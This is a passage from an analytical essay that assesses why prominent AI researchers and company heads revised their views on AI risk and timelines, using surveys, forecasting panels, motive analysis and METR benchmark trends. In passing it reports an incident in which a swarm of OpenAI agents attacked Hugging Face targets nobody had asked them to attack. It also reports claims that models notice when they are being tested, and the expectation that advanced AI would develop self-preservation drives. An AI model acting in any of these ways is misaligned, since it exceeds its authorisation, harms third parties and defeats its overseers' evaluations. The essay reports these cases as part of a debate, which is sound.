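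The field also disagreed on what to do. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Most respondents (72%) wanted more safety research, which people on both sides of the debate over pace can support.

### Different people in each survey

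AI Impacts finds a new set of respondents for every survey, so the forecast date can move without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 40 researchers give an 80% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2045 and 60 give a 20% chance. The average is 44%. If 50 more researchers join who all say 80%, and the original 100 keep their forecasts, the average rises to 56%. The year when the average reaches 50% has then moved from after 2045 to before it.

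This is a serious problem for comparisons over many years. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so many of them could hardly have taken part in 2016. A change in where researchers come from could also shift the result, because those who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

Turnover in the field is a less convincing explanation for the jump between 2022 and 2023, because a field doesn't replace that many of its members in a year. AI Impacts added four new venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Most of the 13-year shift probably came from people who changed their minds, though the surveys can't show how many did or how far each moved.

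One survey from before ChatGPT did follow the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes a group who answered in both 2016 and 2019, and their combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that this could easily have been chance, but it gives no sign that researchers were already shortening their timelines in those years.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. The response rate was 21% in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, but only 10% in December 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading companies, who see the newest models first, are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds its respondents.

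Self-selection can greatly affect the results of surveys about AI risk. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Few AI researchers are as self-selected as people who choose to attend such an event, and the 2023 results would look very different if mainly worried people had replied. Still, when nine out of ten people don't answer, even a moderate difference between those who reply and those who don't could move the median by several points. If the same sort of person replies each time, this distorts the level more than the trend, but the falling response rate makes that harder to assume.

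### How wording moves the date by decades

Some respondents get a different question. They first say when machines will be able to take over four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and name another that they think will be among the last to be automated. Then they say when machines will be able to do *all* occupations better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents put the chance of this at 50% by 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks.

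This makes little sense if an occupation is a collection of tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people how hard some of them are. Some may imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or assume that employers must adopt the machines. Only the question about tasks mentions that science will continue without disruption. An outsider who quotes 2047 as the field's view has picked one of its two answers to almost the same question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the two and showing how widely individual forecasts differ.

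The direction of change is much more reliable than either date. The forecast for all occupations moved earlier each time, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024, and so did the forecast for all tasks. The direction also held across a smaller difference in wording. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a year and asks for a probability, and gives the other half a probability and asks for a year. In 2023, respondents given years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Both were shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

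Comparing different surveys is riskier. Years before ChatGPT, Müller and Bostrom got a date of 2040 to 2050, close to what AI Impacts found in 2023 and 2024. But the two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the similar dates don't show that researchers had returned to an older view. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference for people who had chosen to work on artificial general intelligence.

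AGI already exists under a loose enough definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small and too different from earlier ones to show that the field has moved again since 2024, but it does show that researchers looking at the same systems can disagree about whether AGI already exists.

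### Months of argument, little agreement

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would agree more if they had time to hear one another's reasons, which a survey of a few minutes doesn't allow. From June to October, 80 experts on various global risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, estimated the chances of several disasters. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts to one another, and could revise them. The months of discussion barely brought the two groups closer together. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

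The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, so both groups might have changed their estimates after seeing it. In 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject, in an *adversarial collaboration*, where people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read and argue for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median stayed near 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years, and included outcomes less extreme than extinction, the medians were much closer, at about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics mostly expected the world to change more slowly, and people to have time to respond.

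These results make the reversals of 2023 look less typical. Hinton and Bengio said that recent systems had changed their minds, but the 22 participants had access to the same systems, spent far longer on the arguments than most researchers, and mostly kept their original views. However, the institute picked them because they already disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. The experiment is good evidence that arguments seldom settle this dispute, but weaker evidence about how a researcher with no firm view would react.

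### The same people, asked twice

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, differs from AI Impacts' surveys in that it questions many of the same people more than once. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

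The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one point and 11% moved down by more than one point. This is the best evidence about how individuals change their minds, and it does not show widespread reversals. The group average rose a little because slightly more people made large moves up than down.

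One point is a large change on this scale, however. Someone who went from 8.0 to 8.9 would have gone from expecting AI to be about as important as electricity to expecting it to be almost as important as agriculture, and would still count among the 74%. The question also covers only importance, so people who agree that AI will be as important as agriculture can still disagree completely about whether it will kill them.

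The panel expects AGI later than most of the researchers who reversed their views would. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

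Reports that give 2050 as the expected date leave out the other 20%. On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them, so the date comparable with AI Impacts' dates is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers that may come from different people.

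The comparison is still odd. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave even odds that machines would do *every* task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a date about 15 years later for a target that seems much easier. This may be partly because the institute asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, which could be years after it arrived if some members set a high standard. According to a discussion of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute had already corrected a report that misinterpreted a forecast with similar wording. The report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress as the best description of events.

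The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar miss on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert had predicted 14% accuracy for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. These results make the panel's 2050 date for AGI harder to rely on as a correction to Hinton and Bengio, though they don't prove that it is too late, since a system can do well on tests and badly in most jobs.

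On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the community's dates for AGI moved later between 2025 and 2026. Its main question is unusual in requiring physical skill. The system has to assemble a model car from instructions, as well as hold a long conversation and pass written tests. A forecaster could therefore be impressed by new language models and still push the date back because robots were disappointing. The group of forecasters also changes over time, as it does in the AI Impacts surveys, so a shift in the date may not mean that individual people changed their minds.

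### Familiarity and concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that what researchers have read partly explains why some came to fear AI progress while others who saw the same progress did not. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% were from industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

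Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These clusters are loose tendencies. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least 20% agreed with both.

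Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the usual name for the idea behind Hinton's subgoals and Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think others overstated the risks. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

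The link is real but weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The direction of cause is also unclear. Learning about the argument may make people worried, people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and someone's job could produce both. The roughly ten safety researchers know these terms from work, and they probably chose that work because they were concerned. Most of them came from the fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey. Ten people whose answers differed so much from the rest could create a weak correlation across the whole sample, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

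Field also ran an experiment to separate cause from effect. He randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three with warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and compared their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people were left at that point, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reading a few pages by Stuart Russell would make most sceptics worried about AI.

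Bengio's history fits that result better than it fits Field's explanation, since he had known Russell's argument for years before he acted on it.

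## Emotional, social and financial explanations of the reversals

The researchers who raised the alarm mostly say they changed their views because of what AI systems can do. Their critics suspect other causes, such as fear, guilt, friends, publicity or money. Bengio agrees that feelings matter, but he thinks they mostly keep researchers from seeing the danger. If causes like these produced the reversals, outsiders can learn less about AI from the reversals than it seems.

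### When a motive counts against a statement

Suppose a man selling his house tells a buyer that the roof is sound. His obvious motive to say so makes his word poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the roof leaks. He would call the roof sound in either case, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the buyer should have the roof inspected. If he tells her that the roof leaks, she can believe him, because he would be unlikely to say that about a sound roof.

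In the same way, a researcher's motive weakens his testimony only if he would have said the same thing had AI been harmless. Motives also matter much more when readers have to take his word for a claim, as with Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% risk of catastrophe. They don't matter for Hinton's comparison of digital copies with brains, because anyone who understands it can check it.

If one of these motives were at work, it should affect when researchers speak, what they say and what they pay for saying it.

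| Suspected motive | Timing | Content | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear or guilt late in life | Near the end of a career or after a family event | Remorse and dark forecasts, few technical reasons | Possibly high |
| Attention for a repentant pioneer | When the press is interested | Dramatic confession | Less than the attention is worth |
| Influence of friends | Soon after friends speak | The same arguments, figures and phrases | Low, since friends approve |
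| Commercial interest | Before a share sale or a new law | Very powerful products, and rules that rivals find hard to meet | Less than the expected gain |
| A wish to think well of one's work, which works against reversal | Late, after evidence that is hard to ignore | Reassuring arguments until then | Painful doubts about one's own career |

### Fear, age and a grandchild

On 31 May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. That August, Bengio wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing something useful for humanity. He meant that he was reconsidering whether the direction of his research fitted his values. He also wrote that he had a 20-month-old grandchild whom he loved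 very much and thought about a lot, and that on some days he wished he could brush the thought of catastrophe away.

Bengio's love for his grandchild could help to explain why he changed his research, but it doesn't explain why he cut his timeline. The child was 20 months old in August 2023, and so was born around December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. That doesn't fit the timing of Bengio's concern, which grew only in the winter and spring of 2023. Love for a grandchild is also a reason to care more about a risk, not a reason to think it more likely. If two researchers agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe, the one with a grandchild may be the one who changes jobs.

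Hinton told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. That doesn't show that his fear came before his change of view, since anyone who had just concluded that machines might replace humanity could lose sleep over it. Mood does influence what people say about the future. Noah Smith, a commentator who is not an AI researcher, admitted in 2026 that a bad mood had darkened one of his essays, and Hinton says he is gloomier about AI when he feels slightly depressed. A temporary mood might explain why an estimate is higher in one interview than in the next, but it can't explain why Hinton and Bengio have held their new views for more than three years.

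Age doesn't explain much either. Hinton was 75 and Hofstadter 78 when they spoke out in 2023, which fits the idea that people reassess their work late in life. But Bengio was 59, LeCun, at 62, didn't change his view, and Knuth, at 88, changed his opinion only about what AI can do in mathematics. The wider field's timelines shortened too, and half of the respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had worked in their area for five years or less, too short a time to feel guilty about a life's work.

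### The repentant pioneer

A scientist who turns against his own invention makes a good story, and Lazarus called Hinton's change an "Oppenheimer-style U-turn". In May 2023 Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal and used to work at Google, described Hinton's interviews as a late-life redemption tour. She said he hadn't supported Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they took real risks at Google much earlier in their careers.

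Hinton told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets, and Bengio publicly rejected a headline that cast him as remorseful, whereas a researcher who wanted attention for repenting would presumably play up his remorse. The press seems to have created much of the impression that they were repenting. Whittaker's criticism of Hinton's priorities is fair, but Hinton could be right about digital intelligence even if he neglected his colleagues at Google.

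Publicity is a more plausible motive for Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 170 million views. When a Fox News presenter asked him the next day whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all".

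Pirate Wires, a technology and politics site, later reported that a communications firm that also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky had been trying to book an interview for Coxon that same day. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile article, adds that Coxon told the *Washington Post* he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though about ten people in a group chat had helped to spread it. The firm's email dates from the day after the post, so this narrower answer may be true even if the Pirate Wires report is right. If the report is right, though, his answer on Fox was incomplete at best.

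Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that Pirate Wires didn't challenge what Coxon had said about the risk. Someone who thinks humanity is in danger has at least as much reason to want publicity as someone who wants to be famous, so getting professional help with publicity doesn't show which he is. Doubts about his candour matter for claims only he can vouch for. But his central claim, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, no longer depends on his word, because a senior colleague at Anthropic publicly agreed with him the next day.

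### Friends and former students

Hinton and Bengio both had friends who were worried about AI. Hinton told Lazarus that he talked regularly to his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who was "quite concerned". Bengio thanked 15 people at the end of his 2023 essay, including David Krueger, a former doctoral student in his lab who proposed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

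Hinton and Hofstadter also had friends who did not come to share their alarm. LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto as a young researcher, Melanie Mitchell wrote her thesis under Hofstadter, and Hinton had invested in Aidan Gomez's company. Krueger's conversations with Bengio before 2017 shifted Bengio's views somewhat but didn't get him to change his research. Friends probably gave Bengio arguments that he took up once the new models made them seem urgent.

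Influence is easier to see in three statements from September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, answered that "we really do earnestly believe" it could. The following week, the Reuters reporters Abraham and Kalia quoted Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, as writing "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all". The three men were repeating one another's words, and two had worked on AI safety professionally. Although they made these statements within about a week, that doesn't mean all three reached a new conclusion that week.

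Coxon may not have reached a new conclusion either. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls him a "long-time AGI doomer". Goertzel says Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, then chose when to go public with their support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar concerns, has said that he counselled Coxon before the resignation.

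If Goertzel is right, Coxon's work at the companies didn't cause his belief, though it could have strengthened it. Coxon told Axios that models notice when people are testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of working with them (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). Someone who was already worried when he started the work might read too much into this behavior, but he would also be likely to look for it.

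### Money on both sides

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, argued that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which others can download and modify. Heavy regulation would hurt such models most. LeCun, whose employer Meta released open models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that favoured themselves. He didn't accuse Hinton and Bengio of this, but thought they were giving the lobbyists arguments to use. Hinton replied that his departure from Google didn't fit Ng's theory.

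He was right, because a Google employee who wanted to raise the company's value or burden its rivals had little reason to leave. The theory doesn't fit Bengio's change of mind either. He now runs LawZero, which raises money to address AI risk and so benefits when people worry about it, but he founded it two years after his reversal.

The financial explanation fits the company heads better. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale by the time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thought the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. A reputation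 for caution would reassure investors, and smaller rivals would find it harder to raise money.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion article, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, but a start-up may not be able to. It also argues that legal liability for harm, which it says Amodei's essay leaves out, grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. The argument about audits has some merit, but Amodei proposed his scheme for companies that build the most capable models, so it wouldn't apply to most start-ups. Meta, which the article names as the most exposed competitor, is also a large company.

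Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the centre and were instead choosing their own evaluators and setting the terms of the audits. One would expect this from a company that wanted to look safe while giving up little. A company that feared its own products might also prefer this arrangement, because it would still find outside control inconvenient.

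Coxon's post gives a reason to doubt that the fear is mainly a sales pitch. In the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press, and express more fear in private. If they were using fear to sell, they should sound more alarmed in public than among colleagues. But this is the word of one former employee, and investors can't hear the private conversations.

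Critics of the warnings also have financial interests. When LeCun worked at Meta, the company wanted freedom to release open models, and Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. Because people can profit from both alarm and reassurance, a financial motive is a reason to check someone's claims, but it is weak evidence of which side is right.

### Harms that already exist

Gebru and Whittaker object to the warnings mainly because they think talk of a future machine takeover draws attention away from what companies already do with AI, such as surveillance and discrimination. Gebru objected especially when the warnings came from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies.

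Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that companies might welcome a debate about extinction because it is more comfortable for them than one about military AI systems, which already help to kill people. If she is right, companies should say little in their warnings about present harms, especially harms they cause themselves. Amodei's September essay only partly fits this. It covers economic disruption and cyberattacks, and one of its two main reasons for slowing down is an attack that had already happened, by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But that was a rival's failure, and Amodei described similar incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, as less severe.

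The objection fits the scientists less well. Hinton loathed autonomous weapons long before 2023 and, according to Lazarus, gave up a job in the United States over government funding of AI. Bengio helped bring about a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022. Whether society should deal with discrimination or loss of control first is a real question, but the answer doesn't change how likely either is.

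### A reason to look away

Bengio thinks psychology mostly discourages reversals. People want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so it hurts to consider that the work might do great harm. They dismiss the thought or take comfort in reassuring arguments, which is how he explains his own earlier habit of "looking the other way". This would also explain why he took four years after reading Stuart Russell's book to change his research.

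If this pressure is strong, a reversal like Bengio's is better evidence than a warning from someone who had always opposed the technology. Bengio had an incentive to keep believing that his research was a good idea, so his change of mind is more surprising.

But it's hard to show how strong the pressure is in the field as a whole. If it were strong, people with no career in AI should worry more than those who build it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, but some of the experts had probably chosen the subject out of worry, which makes the comparison less reliable. Russell had as much invested in AI as almost anyone, and still warned of the danger years before Bengio did.

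Bengio's explanation could also become an excuse to treat sceptics' calm as self-protection and ignore their arguments. Bengio avoids this by applying the explanation to himself. He wrote that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking, and that people with strong positions on both sides should examine the feelings behind their certainty. He has built his career on AI safety since 2023, so the same wish to think well of his work now gives him a reason to overrate the danger.

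### What a costly statement can prove

People often trust a warning more if the speaker gave something up to make it. Economists call this a *costly signal*, a statement that is more believable because someone who didn't mean it would be unwilling to make the sacrifice. The sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

A simple example shows the limit. Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of believing that AI is very dangerous if it is, and a 30% chance of believing it if it isn't. If warnings are free and even bring some benefit, perhaps 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers will give one. The chance of hearing a warning is then

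- if AI is dangerous: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%
- if it isn't: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52%

The Bayes factor is 64 / 52, or about 1.2. Now suppose that a warning costs the researcher most of his savings, so that only 10% of believers give one and no non-believers do. The two chances fall to 6% and 3%, and the Bayes factor rises to 2. A higher cost won't raise it further, because it has already eliminated insincere warnings and the factor now depends only on the researcher's own reliability, which is 60% against 30%.

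In the example, nine out of ten researchers who believe in the danger say nothing. So when researchers have a lot to lose by speaking, their silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

| Speaker | What it cost | What he kept | Reversal or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | The rest of a part-time career at 75 | His wealth and standing | Both |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | The risk of losing most of his family's wealth | The equity, in the end | Mostly disclosure |
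| Coxon, 2026 | Unvested Anthropic shares and his job | OpenAI shares | Probably disclosure |
| Chughtai, 2026 | Unknown; he had already left | Unknown | Probably disclosure |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Possible trouble with his employer | His job | Disclosure |
| Amodei, 2026 | Access for outside evaluators, later a short delay | His company's position | Reversal on pace, not on danger |

Hinton gave up less by resigning than the headlines made it seem. He had sold his company to Google for $44 million, and he told Lazarus that he found technical work harder and harder because he had to remember so many details. He might well have retired soon anyway, so the resignation adds little to his credibility. Admitting that he had been wrong about brains for 49 years was probably harder for him, because his scientific judgment had made him famous.

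Kokotajlo took the largest known financial risk of the six. When he left OpenAI in 2024, departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. He refused, although by his own account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI withdrew the threat after it became public, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His decision leaves little doubt that he meant what he said. He had worried about advanced AI before he joined, but had since lost confidence that OpenAI would handle it responsibly. His willingness to lose the shares is therefore strong evidence of his opinion of the company, but weaker evidence about when AGI will come or how dangerous it will be.

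Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their shares. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion article hostile to Anthropic, gives roughly $1.5 trillion as the company's value at its stock-market listing, so even a modest grant could have become valuable. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, but they give no reason to doubt him, since a warning that damaged OpenAI would have cost him money. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. This admission is easier to believe because it weakened his own story.

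According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Jacob Coxon saw himself as saying in public what AI researchers discuss in private. By his own account, he hadn't revealed a secret or changed his views, but he had changed his mind about taking part and about what he was willing to ask for. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he thought even a temporary pause in improving AI might be necessary.

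No one has reported that Hubinger gave anything up. In his reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic has warned about AI for years, so an employee can say this without embarrassing the company much. But he also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. That is awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public, and it comes from the person in charge of the work. His statement about the plan is more informative than the percentage, although the percentage made the news.

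### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei had warned of the danger well before September 2026, in a 38-page essay that January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his concern that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. He still opposed a substantial slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, praised parts of the essay but read it as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

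In September, Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

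He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. He wasn't asking anyone to halt training, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

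Amodei denied that he should have supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, and that studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out that governments could have used the time to start on treaties and regulators, without needing a dangerous model to study. Bengio had stressed this use of time in 2024.

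The timing fits both his explanation and his critics'. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, and the share sale was approaching in September. He had worked on AI's risks since 2016, before Anthropic existed, so his worry is much older than the sale. But an old and sincere worry doesn't explain why he called for a slowdown that month, and he could have believed what he said while also seeing that it would help the company.

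How much Anthropic gave up commercially is a better guide, and it gave up little. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within a day, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, so Anthropic hardly fell behind by making it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion there for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei might have published much the same essay if the danger had been smaller than he thinks, so its publication is weak evidence of the danger. The attack he cites is better evidence because outside investigators examined it, so nobody has to rely on his account.

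In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he called for laws including speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

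Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, was appalled by how small this promise was. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that Anthropic builds six more generations of models once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. The promise also leaves Anthropic free to sell the new model during those two weeks and to keep using older ones for research. If Anthropic kept a finished model off the market for several months while OpenAI sold a comparable one, that decision would be much harder to explain as advertising.

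## How the revised views have fared against later events

Doubts about motive matter less once readers can check claims against events. If Hinton and Bengio were responding to real information in 2023, later events should fit their new views better than their old ones. Advances in capability clearly do. AI agents have also misbehaved in some of the ways that worried the two men, but nothing has yet tested their forecasts of catastrophe.

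### From four minutes to a working week

When Hinton explained his change of mind in May 2023, he said of machines more intelligent than people, "I think they're very close to it now" (Fortune). As a description of GPT-4, this was too generous. The best available measure is METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance falls to one half. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

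Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round figures.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of seven months since 2019. At that slower pace, GPT-4's four minutes would have grown to only a little over two hours by February 2026. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours is well above the older trend.

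Growth like this favours the revised views because a forecast of human-level AI in 5 to 20 years depended on something like it happening soon, while longer forecasts were compatible with it but didn't require it. It doesn't refute someone who expected human-level AI in 2060, because progress could be fast now and stall later.

However, the time horizons make AI agents look more capable than they are. METR's contractors are new to each task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90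 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He calls the tasks contrived and the people METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample. Problems with the sample affect the estimated time horizons more than how fast they grow. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error grew with the length of the task, which is possible, since METR lacks reliable human times for some tasks and has to estimate them. The complaint about contrived tasks is harder to answer, because models can improve rapidly on tidy problems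 and much more slowly on untidy ones.

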